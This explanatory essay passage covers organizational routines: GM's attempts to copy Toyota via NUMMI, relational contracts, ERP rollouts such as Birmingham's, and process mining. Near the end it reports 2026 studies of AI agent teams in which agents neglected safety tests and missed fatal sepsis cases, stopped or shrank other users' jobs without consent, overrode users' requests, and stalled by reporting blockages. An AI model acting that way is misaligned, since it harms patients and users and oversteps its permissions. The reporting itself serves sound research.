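The adjusted figure for Fremont is the sum of 24.2 hours by hourly staff and 4.9 by salaried staff. The adjustment accounts for NUMMI's car needing less work, and it reduces the fall in hours from more than half to about a third. Toyota's design was also unusually easy to build, which may account for some of the remaining improvement. But Takaoka built similar cars, so the small gap between NUMMI and Takaoka is good evidence that Toyota had copied its plant successfully.

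Absence fell to 3 or 4 percent, and workers filed only about 30 grievances in the first four years. Fear of losing their jobs again may explain the change. About 40 percent of those laid off from the old plant were still unemployed at the end of 1983, and some workers told Adler that managers played on this fear. The union's bargaining chairman, George Nano, replied that many other plants had closed without any such improvement. He thought the workers would have gone back to their old ways if the old managers had returned.

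Careful hiring is a weaker explanation. Applicants went through three days of tests, but NUMMI eventually hired most of the former GM workers who applied, including well-known militants. The laid-off workers who didn't apply had probably found good jobs elsewhere, so NUMMI may not have had the best of the old workforce to choose from.

### Van Nuys and other GM plants

GM hoped to use NUMMI as a model for its other plants. In 1987 it introduced teams at one of them, a sports car plant in Van Nuys, Los Angeles. *State's Two Car Plants* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) compared Van Nuys with NUMMI. Van Nuys needed about 32 hours of labor per car, against 25 at NUMMI. On a typical day, 17 percent of its workers were absent, against 6 percent at NUMMI. According to a leaked audit covering one month, about 35 percent of Van Nuys cars passed the final inspection without needing repairs, while NUMMI's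 figure over 13 months was 85 percent.

The difference in hours is hard to interpret because the plants made different cars, and NUMMI had 220 robots while Van Nuys had 24. But the robots don't explain the absenteeism. Van Nuys had installed electric boards and chimes like NUMMI's, and workers were officially allowed to stop the line. A few months after the change, the plant manager sent them a letter complaining that they stopped it too often. One worker said nobody on his team had learned the others' jobs. Another described a supervisor trying to hammer a panel into the wrong side of a car to keep the line going. GM soon closed the plant.

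Something similar happened at a GM parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, which Helper visited in 1990. Managers trained the workers in statistics and asked for suggestions. The workers sent in many ideas and carefully charted the quality of their work, but management had assigned nobody to read any of it, and the workers soon gave up.

Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised GM, told a radio program about a manager whose vice president ordered him to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. The manager knew at once that photographs couldn't capture workers' motivation or their relations with management. Intel had a similar rule of copying everything, but it also copied how its engineers handled changes and faults.

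### Tools and habits

Spear and Bowen spent four years studying more than 40 plants, some of which used Toyota's system. They concluded that visitors mistake the tools for the system. Toyota regards kanban cards and andon cords as temporary responses to particular problems, and drops them when it finds something better. It sometimes adds inventory, although many outsiders think the system's main purpose is to keep inventory low.

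"Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System" argues that the lasting part of the system is a habit of treating every job as an experiment. The instructions for installing a seat, for example, rest on the predictions that a trained worker can do it in 55 seconds and that the seat will be sound. If either prediction fails, people look for the cause. They improve the work in the same way, under a teacher's guidance. One factory team aimed to cut the time needed to switch a machine between parts from 15 minutes to five, but only got it down to seven and a half. When Hajime Ohba, a senior Toyota manager, asked why, he found that the team had never predicted how much time each improvement would save, so they couldn't learn anything from missing the target.

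Supervisors teach this habit mainly by asking questions, such as how a worker knows the job is going correctly. People who learn this way often can't explain the system, even though they use it all day. Spear and Bowen tried to state it as four rules: all work is specified in detail, requests go directly to one designated person, each product follows one simple path, and the people who do the work improve it by experiment.

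The habit also keeps Toyota's methods changing, which makes them harder to copy. At a mattress factory run by Aisin Seiki, a Toyota Group company, productivity rose 38 percent between 1986 and 1988, and by 1997 it was 108 percent above its 1986 level. A competitor that had perfectly copied the factory of 1988 and then changed nothing would have been a third less productive than the original in 1997.

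This explanation fits Van Nuys, which had the boards and chimes but discouraged people from reacting to faults. NUMMI also supports it, because the plant kept about two days' worth of parts, compared with two hours' worth at Takaoka, and still came close to Takaoka's results. But the explanation doesn't fit everyone at GM, since some of its managers had worked at NUMMI for years and understood very well that the tools weren't enough. According to a summary of Inkpen's *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (2008), the first advisers to return from NUMMI were isolated because they and their colleagues had no shared language for what the advisers had learned.

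### Why copying part of the system can fail

Helper and Henderson cite the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who argued that methods like Toyota's spread slowly because they are complementary. An andon cord is useful if a team leader comes when a worker pulls it, and keeping team leaders ready to help is useful if workers call them. Suppose that installing only the cord costs a plant $1 million a year in stoppages and adding only the team leaders costs $1 million in wages, but doing both saves $5 million. A cautious manager who makes only one of the changes will lose money and conclude that Toyota's methods don't work.

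Inkpen reports that GM first installed andon cords and error-prevention devices in plants that had no teams to support them, and the attempt failed.

Helper and Henderson cite a study of American firms that sold parts to both Toyota and US carmakers. From 1990 to 1996, the average supplier cut defects by 50 percent in parts for Toyota but by only 26 percent in parts for its largest American customer. These suppliers evidently knew how to make better parts. Either they needed Toyota's cooperation to use that knowledge, or the American customer gave them less reason to use it.

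Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of complex strategies*, built a model to examine whether complexity alone could deter imitators. It varies how many elements a strategy has and how much they interact. A simple calculation shows why both matter. If a plant's success depends on 50 practices, and an imitator copies each one correctly with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is

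0.95^50 ≈ 0.08.

The average imitator would get two or three practices wrong. If the practices didn't interact, the imitator would still get about 95 percent of the benefit. If a single mistake could ruin everything, 92 percent of imitators would fail.

But an imitator can find and fix mistakes. If each round of checking has a 50 percent chance of correcting any given mistake, the chance of a perfect copy rises from 8 percent on the first attempt to 28 percent after one round, 53 percent after two and 92 percent after five.

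If a production system consists of 50 practices, an imitator who can compare the copy with the original has only those 50 to check. One who knows only that the copy performs badly may have to search much longer. If three practices are wrong, and fixing one or two of them makes no visible difference, there are 19,600 possible sets of three to consider. The simulations in *Reproducing Knowledge* suggest that better information about the original matters most for moderately complex strategies, because outsiders can copy simple ones without it and even the owners fail to replicate very intricate ones.

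Toyota's system seems to work even when some of its details are changed. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that Toyota copied its production methods as faithfully as it could but redesigned much of its approach to employment. In Japan it relied on lifetime employment, company unions and seniority-based pay, whereas at NUMMI it worked with an American industrial union and put a promise to avoid layoffs in the contract. The plant still performed almost as well as Takaoka.

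GM could compare its plants with NUMMI whenever it liked, so complexity can't be the whole reason it failed to copy Toyota. At Van Nuys it also left out things it could see, such as the promise to avoid layoffs. That looks more like unwillingness to accept everything the system required than a copying error.

Van Nuys also had to change its methods while it kept producing cars. *How Much to Copy?* (2010) points out that imitation can help a firm by dislodging it from its current practices, apart from the value of what it copies. At Fremont, the two-year closure and a new union contract had already done much to dislodge the old practices, while Van Nuys tried to fit new practices around its old ones.

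### Not knowing what caused the success

Imitators may also fail because nobody can tell which practices made the original successful, a problem economists call causal ambiguity. *Uncertain Imitability* (Lippman and Rumelt, 1982) models an industry in which new firms can't know how efficient they will be until they enter. Suppose entering costs $10 million, and one entrant in ten finds an efficient way of working and earns $80 million, while the others earn nothing. Entrants earn $8 million on average, so entering isn't worthwhile, even though everyone can see the successful firms making large profits.

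GM misread the causes of Toyota's success. In the 1970s its managers credited low Japanese wages. From 1980 to 1985 it spent more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than Toyota and Honda together were worth at the time.

Adler and colleagues report that Toyota's own managers didn't know which policies explained its exports or which would work in America. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, recalled heated arguments about whether American workers would pull the andon cord just to get a rest. Toyota settled the question by installing the cord and seeing whether they did.

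Lippman and Rumelt assume that an entrant can't reduce this uncertainty in advance. In the car industry, though, people learned a lot from each other's attempts. NUMMI showed that Toyota's methods didn't depend on Japanese workers or a compliant union. They didn't depend on advanced machinery either, since NUMMI was less automated than a typical GM small-car plant. By 1991, researchers had published detailed comparisons of carmakers around the world. Causal ambiguity is therefore a good explanation for GM's mistakes in the early 1980s, but a poor one for its slow progress in the 1990s. Helper and Henderson attribute much of that delay to distrust between GM and its workers and suppliers.

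### How far rivals caught up

Inkpen (2005), in *Learning through alliances*, found that GM had steadily improved its quality and productivity relative to its main competitors over the previous few decades, and that knowledge from NUMMI was a key reason. Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* criticizes NUMMI's admirers, but it also insists that American carmakers adopted Toyota's system. MIT Sloan Management Review's *RIP NUMMI & Elevator Pitches* is therefore too pessimistic in describing NUMMI's lessons as nearly impossible to transfer.

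By Helper and Henderson's account, GM had adopted most of Toyota's production practices across the company by some point in the 2000s, largely because managers trained at NUMMI, or at GM's experimental Saturn division, gradually moved to other plants. One of these managers went to a GM engine plant in Michigan, according to Lean Blog's *Lessons from NUMMI's Closing* (2010), whose writer worked there. By 2012, quality rankings for Chevrolet, GM's largest brand, were approaching those of Toyota and Honda. The improvement came too late to prevent GM's bankruptcy in 2009.

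The two decades are a poor estimate of how long the learning itself takes, because GM spent some of those years denying that it had a problem and others changing some plants while neglecting the rest. With Toyota in charge, the Fremont workers reached nearly Japanese standards within two years of starting production.

### What a more capable observer could overcome

An AI with months of video from a Toyota plant would notice things that executives on a tour miss. It could follow what happened after each pull of the cord, including who came to help and whether the job's instructions later changed. It would probably also have read Spear and Bowen. It should therefore easily tell the habits from the tools, but the people in its own plant would still have to acquire those habits. NUMMI gave its production workers more than 250 hours of training in their first six months.

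Causal ambiguity would be harder to overcome by watching. *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage* distinguishes the ambiguity inherent in a strategy from the ambiguity a particular challenger perceives. A better observer can reduce only the second. If every Toyota plant uses cords and team leaders together, even perfect records won't show what the cords would achieve alone. The AI would need to run experiments or find plants that had adopted different parts of the system. GM's partial copies might be useful for this if somebody had kept good records of them.

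Knowing which practices belong together would help the AI make a plan, but the plant would still have to adopt them together, and its managers would have to accept the costs. At Van Nuys, even a perfect understanding of the andon cord would have done little good while the manager was rebuking workers for pulling it.

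## Routines as truces between people with different interests

The workers at Van Nuys knew how to stop the assembly line, but their manager complained when they did. A routine depends on people's willingness as well as their know-how. Nelson and Winter's second claim is that a routine also settles a conflict. An organization's members want different things, and a routine can run only once they have reached an accommodation, which Nelson and Winter call a truce.

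### What the truce covers

Nelson and Winter point out that routine work rarely matches the official rules. The workday may officially run from nine to five, though little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. People finish tasks well after the deadline, and they judge how urgent a request is by how panicked or furious the message sounds. Everyone expects this and allows for it. If a few people suddenly followed the rules exactly, they could disrupt everyone else's work.

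Under a truce, people still grumble and squabble, but only about as much as usual. Supervisors get the usual amount of work from their staff and don't demand much more. Senior executives stop trying to unseat one another, or at least expect to fail if they try. Nelson and Winter suggest that the best sign of a truce is that members rarely surprise each other.

Enforcement controls only some of what an organization's members do. A store manager who checks on the clerks now and then keeps them from ignoring customers altogether, and a bank's financial controls deter most theft. But unless the work is simple and easy to watch, members keep a lot of discretion. They may use it as the firm would like because they enjoy the work, because someone measures their output, or because they expect the firm to reward them later.

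Nobody writes down all the terms of a truce. Members learn them from how past incidents turned out, so they look at each new action for what it implies about the truce. Suppose the person who schedules the machines at a furniture factory could save a day by ordering glue directly instead of waiting for a slow buyer. The buyer may see this as the first step in taking over purchasing and object strongly, and a scheduler who expects that reaction may never try. Nelson and Winter conclude that fear of breaking the truce can rule out changes that look obvious and easy to an outsider.

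They gave the idea only about five pages. Lorenz, in *Organisational Routines In the Light of 'Old' Evolutionary Economics*, complains that later researchers studied mainly what members know and neglected their conflicts, and that hardly any work on the conflicts had influenced the field. Part of the reason may be that firms rarely let researchers observe conflicts among their executives.

### A price cut that broke a truce

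Zbaracki and Bergen (2010), in *When Truces Collapse*, observed how one American manufacturer set prices. The marketing department set the list prices, and the sales force negotiated discounts with individual customers. The two departments had different views of the market. They could leave those differences alone when price changes were small, but a large change brought the conflict into the open.

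*The Anatomy of a Price Cut* (Zbaracki, Levy and Bergen, 2007), an earlier paper apparently about the same firm, describes one such change in detail. Zbaracki, Levy and Bergen spent two years following a company that made parts for maintaining machinery and had annual sales of about $1 billion. They interviewed 27 people and sat in on pricing meetings. New factories had reduced the variable cost of one product line by 30 percent, and everyone agreed that its prices should fall.

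The marketing department wanted to cut list prices by nearly a third. It considered the part's end users its customers, and it wanted them and the firm's competitors to notice the cut. The sales force considered distributors its customers, and they cared about the discount and hardly looked at the list price. One salesperson said a general cut would lower prices on 80 percent of the business for no reason. Each side also expected distributors to pocket the price cut the other side proposed.

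The argument became so heated that one analyst expected people to start throwing punches. A task force with more members from marketing than from sales recommended cutting list prices, and the vice president in charge reluctantly agreed. List prices fell by about 25 percent.

The quarrel was partly a factual one about whether distributors or final users responded more to a lower price. The firm could have studied this, but it had no data, and the two sides might well have argued about how to do the study. Their standing in the company was also at stake. Some people in marketing regarded the sales force as an expense the company could do without, so it would have been dangerous for a salesperson to agree that discounts didn't matter.

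This is one episode at one firm, and Zbaracki and colleagues chose it because it was the most vivid, so we can't tell from it how often truces break. But it does show how a truce can be useful. Between them, the two departments tracked the whole market and individual customers, usually without having to agree on which mattered more. A newcomer who copied both departments would also need a way to keep them from arguing.

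### Promises that no court enforces

Economists analyze these truces more precisely as relational contracts, which are agreements that courts can't enforce and that people keep for the sake of future dealings. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, argue that many of the best management practices depend on such agreements. A firm can't write a contract that pays workers for spotting problems nobody has thought of yet.

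In their simplest model, someone who keeps a promise gains C in every period. Someone who breaks it gains a larger amount, D, once, and then only P in each later period, because the other side stops cooperating. Let r be the rate at which the person discounts the future, which is higher if the relationship may end soon. Keeping the promise pays if

C + C/r > D + P/r, or equivalently r < (C − P)/(D − C).

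Suppose a factory owner has promised not to lay off workers whose suggestions make their own jobs unnecessary. The suggestions are worth $10 million a year to the owner. Layoffs would bring in $30 million in the first year instead, but the workers would then offer little, and the owner would gain only $2 million a year. Breaking the promise would therefore gain the owner $20 million once and lose $8 million every year after that, so the promise is worth keeping if the owner's annual discount rate, r, is below 8/20, or 40 percent. If new machines raise the gain from layoffs to $90 million, the limit falls to 8/80, or 10 percent, and an owner with a discount rate of 20 percent will break the promise. Workers who expect this will withhold their suggestions.

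The model assumes that both sides know what counts as keeping the promise. Gibbons and Henderson think that reaching this shared understanding, which they call the problem of clarity, is often harder than making the promise believable, the problem of credibility. For an andon cord to be useful, workers have to know which faults justify pulling it and what will happen if they pull it by mistake. They also need some idea of how a supervisor could cheat them. If everyone behaves well, nobody sees cheating or punishment, so people can only guess what either would involve.

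At Credit Suisse First Boston, the owners and the bankers understood their agreement on bonuses differently without realizing it. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had bought the American investment bank First Boston. The bankers thought the rule was to match the market, while the owners thought it was to pay for performance. For two years the whole industry did badly, and both rules led to the same bonuses, which were low but similar to those at other firms. In the third year, the bank did better than before but worse than its competitors, and the owners paid bonuses that were higher than before but lower than those elsewhere. The owners kept to their rule, and many prominent bankers left.

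The welding-equipment maker Lincoln Electric handled a similar surprise better. Its workers in Cleveland earned about as much from discretionary bonuses as from their regular piecework pay. Then losses abroad wiped out record earnings in Cleveland, and nobody had settled which profits the bonus depended on. The company based the bonus on Cleveland's profits and had to borrow money to pay it.

Gibbons and Henderson offer their argument as a hypothesis that still needs careful testing. Its main application is to GM, whose share of the American car market fell from 46 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2009. Helper and Henderson put more weight on GM's lack of unwritten agreements than on its generous written contracts with the union, which many people blame. They point out that inherited health care and pension costs came to about $1,600 per car in 2005, but GM's cars were already selling for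 $3,000 less than comparable Toyotas and Hondas in 2000. GM preferred to base decisions on clear financial measures. It had also long treated both its workers and its suppliers as interchangeable, and a supplier that expects to lose the business to the next low bidder has little reason to do GM a favor.

NUMMI showed, however, that unwritten agreements don't have to take decades to build. GM's managers had to overcome a history of broken trust that a new employer would not have.

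### Whether copies of one AI need a truce

A team of copies of one AI would seem to have no conflicts to settle. The copies have no careers to protect, and a copy in marketing has no reason to fear that the company will get rid of sales. If they all want the same thing, they can trust each other's promises even if they don't expect to deal with each other again.

Having no conflict of interest would remove the problem of credibility, but people could still misunderstand each other. Gibbons and Henderson describe experiments in which pairs of players earned money only if they understood each other's signals. The players had no conflict of interest, yet some pairs took longer than others to develop a shared language, and the languages differed between pairs.

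Copies may also have different goals in practice. If one copy has instructions to raise sales to final users and another to keep distributors happy, they could repeat the manufacturer's argument over list prices. They would also have read different reports over the year. Copies that work for different people have even more reason to disagree. Two studies from late 2026 test teams of agents with a common goal and agents that serve different users.

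In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a common goal and compared a team with a single agent. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

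Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to either spend more or miss cases, and a missed case was fatal.

Teams missed far more cases than single agents did with three of the five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The second task was to build a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. On that task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, only 3 points, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a safer team.

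Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or fix harms they noticed. On the sepsis task, the single agent did 24 points better than the team on average across the models. This gap shrank to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found a harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation depends on another AI model's reading of the agents' records, and it was weaker on the news task.

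Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This brought teams close to the single agent in nearly every case. Among people, giving one programmer that permission could easily start a fight. Copies have no stake in protecting their own work, so they may be able to solve this problem more easily than people can. But the copies had still stayed within their assigned jobs, much as people do under a truce, even though they had no conflict to avoid.

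In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource, and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Either each user had a separate agent, or one coordinating agent served everyone. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got another.

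| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for running AI jobs | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for adding software fixes before a release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

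Some agents behaved like rivals. In the budget scenarios, agents running on the OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than those without it, so the interference may have helped the group while hurting particular users. In the group bookings, agents overrode another user's request at least once in 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model.

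But rivalry accounts for only part of the gap. In the largest budget teams, most agents did nothing. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but had it in view only about half to two thirds of the time. When the researchers reran bookings that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 46 percent came out right without any change, and 73 percent did when the software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 71 to 95 percent, well above the coordinator. The study also has no teams of separate agents working for one user, so it doesn't separate the effect of having different users from the effect of being a team.

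These agents also had little chance to form a truce. They met for a single task, so they could not later return a favor or punish a takeover. In the promise-keeping model, this resembles a relationship that is certain to end, where keeping a promise brings no future benefit. Agents that shared a budget every night for a year and remembered what had happened might behave better, but they might also learn to guard their shares as departments do.

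### Human workers under an AI manager

An AI that manages people has to take account of their truce even if it has no conflicts of its own. Suppose it takes over the furniture factory and sees from the records that little work gets done before 9:30. Telling everyone to start at nine would only enforce the official rule, but the workers could reasonably see it as a change in the terms they work under.

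Closer supervision could have the same effect. Nelson and Winter observe that some workers do only as much as their supervisor makes them do, so the usual level of checking is part of their unwritten bargain. An AI that watched every workbench all day would catch more idleness, but it would also change the bargain for everyone, including those who had been putting in extra effort in return for being left alone.

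An AI's patience would help with clarity, because it could ask each worker what they expected and keep track of what it had promised to whom. Credibility would be harder, because workers would also have to trust the owner, who could cancel the AI's promises overnight by rewriting its instructions. This would matter most if the AI needed the staff to teach it their work, because they would first want a promise about their jobs that they could believe.

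## Writing routines into enterprise software

Thousands of organizations have tried to write their routines into software. Since the 1990s, many have installed enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which handle orders, stock, pay and accounts through one shared database. The best-known suppliers are the German company SAP and the American company Oracle. Each installation tests codification, which means putting know-how into written rules, documents or software, because the organization soon finds out what it forgot to write down.

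Without ERP software, factory staff may type the same order into separate records for sales, the warehouse and accounts. ERP software stores the order once and moves it through a fixed workflow, in which each entry triggers the next step. A workflow specifies more than the engineer's recipe in Nelson and Winter's account, because it also fixes who acts on whose signal. Before the software can run, the firm must decide which event triggers an invoice, who can approve a refund, and what happens when half the goods are missing, even if its staff have always settled such things by talking to each other.

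### One order on paper and in practice

Suppose a hotel orders 40 chairs from the furniture factory. Under the written procedure, a salesperson enters the order, accounts checks that the hotel has paid its earlier bills, and the warehouse clerk picks 40 chairs from stock. When the chairs leave, the clerk records the dispatch and accounts sends the invoice the same day.

The stock record shows 40 chairs, but the clerk knows that six have scratched legs. The clerk phones the hotel, which agrees to take 34 now and the rest on Friday. The form has no space for a split delivery, so the clerk records 40 chairs as sent and asks a friend in accounts to hold the invoice until Friday. The hotel gets its chairs and pays for them.

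Now the factory installs ERP software. The accounts department tells a consultant that dispatch triggers an invoice, which is nearly always true. The next time the clerk splits a delivery, the software immediately bills the hotel for chairs it hasn't received. If the hotel refuses to pay, the software may then block its next order, because the credit check uses the same database.

None of this knowledge is tacit in the strict sense. The clerk could have explained it in a minute, but nobody knew to ask.

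### Birmingham's accounts

Birmingham City Council in England had used SAP software since 1999 and had customized it to fit the way its staff worked. In 2019 it decided to switch to Oracle's system at a cost of about £20 million. It planned to use the software as Oracle had built it and change its own procedures to match. According to the summary of an auditor's report in Computer Weekly's *Auditor*, the council then adapted the software to its existing procedures instead.

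The worst trouble came from bank reconciliation, which means matching the payments on a bank statement to the bills in the accounts. Oracle's standard tool couldn't handle bank files that mixed payments from people who owed the council money with other receipts. Computer Weekly's *How poor IT project management failed Birmingham Oracle implementation* reports that the council learned this from a presentation in 2019, three years before the launch. The proposed options were a lot of manual work or an add-on from Evosys, one of the firms installing the system, but the custom-built tool did not work.

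The system went live in April 2022 and produced more than 70,000 transaction errors, according to a report that trade unions commissioned from Audit Reform Lab (2024), a research group at the University of Sheffield. The council couldn't monitor its budgets or collect overdue debts properly, and by April 2024 it was reportedly spending £250,000 a month on manual bank reconciliation.

Audit Reform Lab thinks that unwritten knowledge was part of the problem. It says that many of the internal processes and "tacit knowledges" that staff had used to produce financial results broke down, which left no simple workaround. It doesn't say what that knowledge was, so the claim is hard to check. UKAuthority's *Birmingham plans steps to deal with IT system delays* cites a local news report that listed poorly defined finance processes and automations that nobody had carried over from SAP among the causes.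 That fits the idea that two decades of customizing had put many of the council's habits into the old software, where people no longer had to think about them.

But people already knew about the bank files, and much of the failure came from ignoring what they knew. The auditor, Grant Thornton, found weak management, high staff turnover and a culture in which officials were reluctant to pass on bad news. One of its auditors told councillors that all the suppliers had advised the council to go live, although key parts had not gone through testing (*Computer Weekly's Why did IT suppliers allow Birmingham City Council to go live (2025)*). Grant Thornton also concluded that the software contributed to the council's financial crisis but was not its fundamental cause.

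Audit Reform Lab adds that the council launched the system without parallel testing, in which staff run the old and new systems side by side and compare the results. Grant Thornton (2024) disputes the group's account of its own role as auditor, but that dispute doesn't affect this point. A parallel run would have given the council a template. Staff could have found missing practices by checking where the two sets of accounts disagreed, without listing every practice beforehand.

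The council started again, this time committed to Oracle's standard procedures. The rebuilt system went live in August 2026 with no "showstopper" faults, according to Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026), which summarizes papers from the program's director. The two attempts had cost £128.1 million. It is early to call the rebuild a success, and it leaves out schools, which the original plan had covered. Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system* describes how head teachers waited months to learn their budgets under the first system.

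In the second attempt, the council also adopted a routine that Oracle had already written, which its staff had to learn, instead of putting Birmingham's own routine into Oracle's software. Before the launch, the director distinguished faults in the system from a "bow wave of people wanting support" (*Computer Weekly's Birmingham Oracle project Data cleansing and resourcing issues*). Other councils have had an easier time with Oracle. In East Sussex, the chief operating officer reported that the finance team had received the first modules well (East Sussex County Council, *Audit Committee Oracle Subgroup*, 2026), though this is a manager's word and not a measurement.

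### Hershey and Lidl

The American chocolate maker Hershey is closer to the example of the hotel's chairs. In the summer of 1999 it launched new systems from SAP and two other suppliers just as shops were ordering for Halloween. It had plenty of candy but failed to deliver about $100 million worth of orders on time. According to later accounts, this was partly because staff had put extra stock wherever they found room before each holiday season, and nobody had entered those places in the new system, so the software couldn't find the candy. Haste probably did more damage, because Hershey had squeezed a four-year project into two and a half years and switched on several systems together in its busiest season.

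The German supermarket chain Lidl gave up on its SAP project in 2018, after seven years and a reported €500 million. SAP's standard retail software valued stock at the price customers would pay, while Lidl used the price it had paid. Lidl had the software changed to fit its method, which made the project more complicated. Everyone involved knew about this practice and could describe it exactly, but Lidl didn't want to give it up. The case is therefore better evidence about a company's willingness to change its routines than about knowledge hidden in them.

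### Firms that gained from the software

Failures like these attract more attention than systems that work. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, studied American firms that had bought SAP licenses and found that they performed better than other firms on a wide range of financial measures. Performance and productivity dipped shortly after installation, as one would expect if staff were relearning how to work together. Better-run firms may have been more likely to buy the software, and the data covered too few years to show its long-run effect. Still, the results suggest that codification does not usually destroy the routines it is meant to capture.

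The gains from enterprise software seem to depend on what else a firm changes. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012), in *Three-Way Complementarities*, found that software for managing staff was associated with much higher productivity in firms that also measured employees' performance and based pay on it. The software brought less benefit alone.

Software doesn't stop people from changing a routine, either. Luciana D'Adderio (2008), in *The Performativity of Routines*, studied how a vehicle manufacturer "froze" its designs, or fixed them so that production could prepare. Software was supposed to enforce the freeze, but engineers sometimes worked around the coded procedure, and their workarounds led to changes in it. A copy of the software would therefore have contained one version of the rules, but not the engineers' sense of when to depart from them.

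### Reconstructing a routine from logs

An ERP system also leaves a detailed trail of what people did. Process mining uses this trail to reconstruct a workflow without interviewing anyone. It needs a log with a case number, an activity and a time for every event. A program then counts how often each activity directly follows another. One established method, the Heuristics Miner, scores the link from activity a to activity b as

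(N_ab − N_ba) / (N_ab + N_ba + 1),

where N_ab is the number of times b comes directly after a, and N_ba is the number of times a comes directly after b. A score near 1 suggests that a regularly leads to b, and a score near 0 suggests no fixed order.

Suppose the furniture factory's log covers 1,000 orders. In 920 of them the credit check comes directly before dispatch, and in 80 it comes directly after. The score is (920 − 80)/1,001, or about 0.84, so the program would draw an arrow from the credit check to dispatch. The log describes the work better than the written procedure does because it includes the 80 exceptions, but it doesn't explain them. They may be mistakes, or the warehouse may have an understanding with accounts that old customers don't have to wait. The hotel's order is even less informative, because it appears in the log as an ordinary sale of 40 chairs with an invoice sent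 a few days late.

### AutoBuddy-Bench

An AI can also read the emails, chats and documents that accompany the log, where people sometimes give their reasons. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents use such material to find office work and do it. Its benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, simulates one company over six months. Software generated the company's employees, projects, transactions and events, then turned them into consistent mailboxes, calendars, files and business records.

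In each trial, an agent got the workspace of one employee on one day. Nobody told it what to do, so it had to work out what the employee owed other people and then send the messages, edit the documents or change the records. The 120 tasks covered 44 employees. The simulator calculated the correct outcome of each task from the company's records and rules, and graded what the agent changed rather than what it reported. A task in the business systems passed only if every relevant record was correct, no unrelated record had changed, and the person who made the request got an email about it.

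Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times each. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Share of tasks found | Score on tasks found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 0.47 | 0.23 |

The overall score is close to the product of the other two columns. GPT-6.1 Sol found almost everything, but in 41 percent of the tasks it started, it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked, compared with 7 percent for Opus 5.5.

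Many of the errors were about who does what. Across all the runs, the agents listed 1,663 tasks that weren't theirs to do. In 60 percent of these cases somebody had already answered the request, and in 28 percent it was addressed to a colleague. The weaker models listed most of the tasks addressed to colleagues, and several of the strongest listed none. Even Opus 5.5 once shared a document with a colleague but left out three outside contacts who should have received it.

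The five strongest models did worst in the business systems, where they scored 0.45 to 0.56 per task, compared with 0.67 to 0.75 on tasks involving messages and documents. Two requests on the same day often concerned the same account. These were separate jobs, but the agents treated them as conflicting rules and asked which to follow. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but in a real office a quick question might be the right response, and a new employee would probably ask it too.

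These scores are encouraging about agents' ability to read an organization's records, but the simulated company was unusually easy to read because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that left readable evidence. An automatic check also confirmed that every request stated what the correct outcome depended on. They needed this to grade the work fairly, but it meant that no task depended on something like the clerk's phone call to the hotel. The agents also began each day with no memory of earlier ones, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent could learn the company's routines over the six months.

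### What never reaches the records

Real records also contain gaps and errors. According to Novaknown, Birmingham had switched off the record of who changed what for more than 18 months, so an AI learning how staff corrected the accounts would have had little data for that period. The officials the government sent to oversee the council warned that missing, inaccurate or duplicated data could make even a well-designed system fail, and an AI that learned from such data would have the same problem.

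Other knowledge is missing because people have no reason to record it. Nobody logs the mistake a colleague caught by glancing at a pallet, or the order a salesperson turned down because the customer sounded unreliable. People who do favors or take shortcuts may make false entries to keep the record looking normal.

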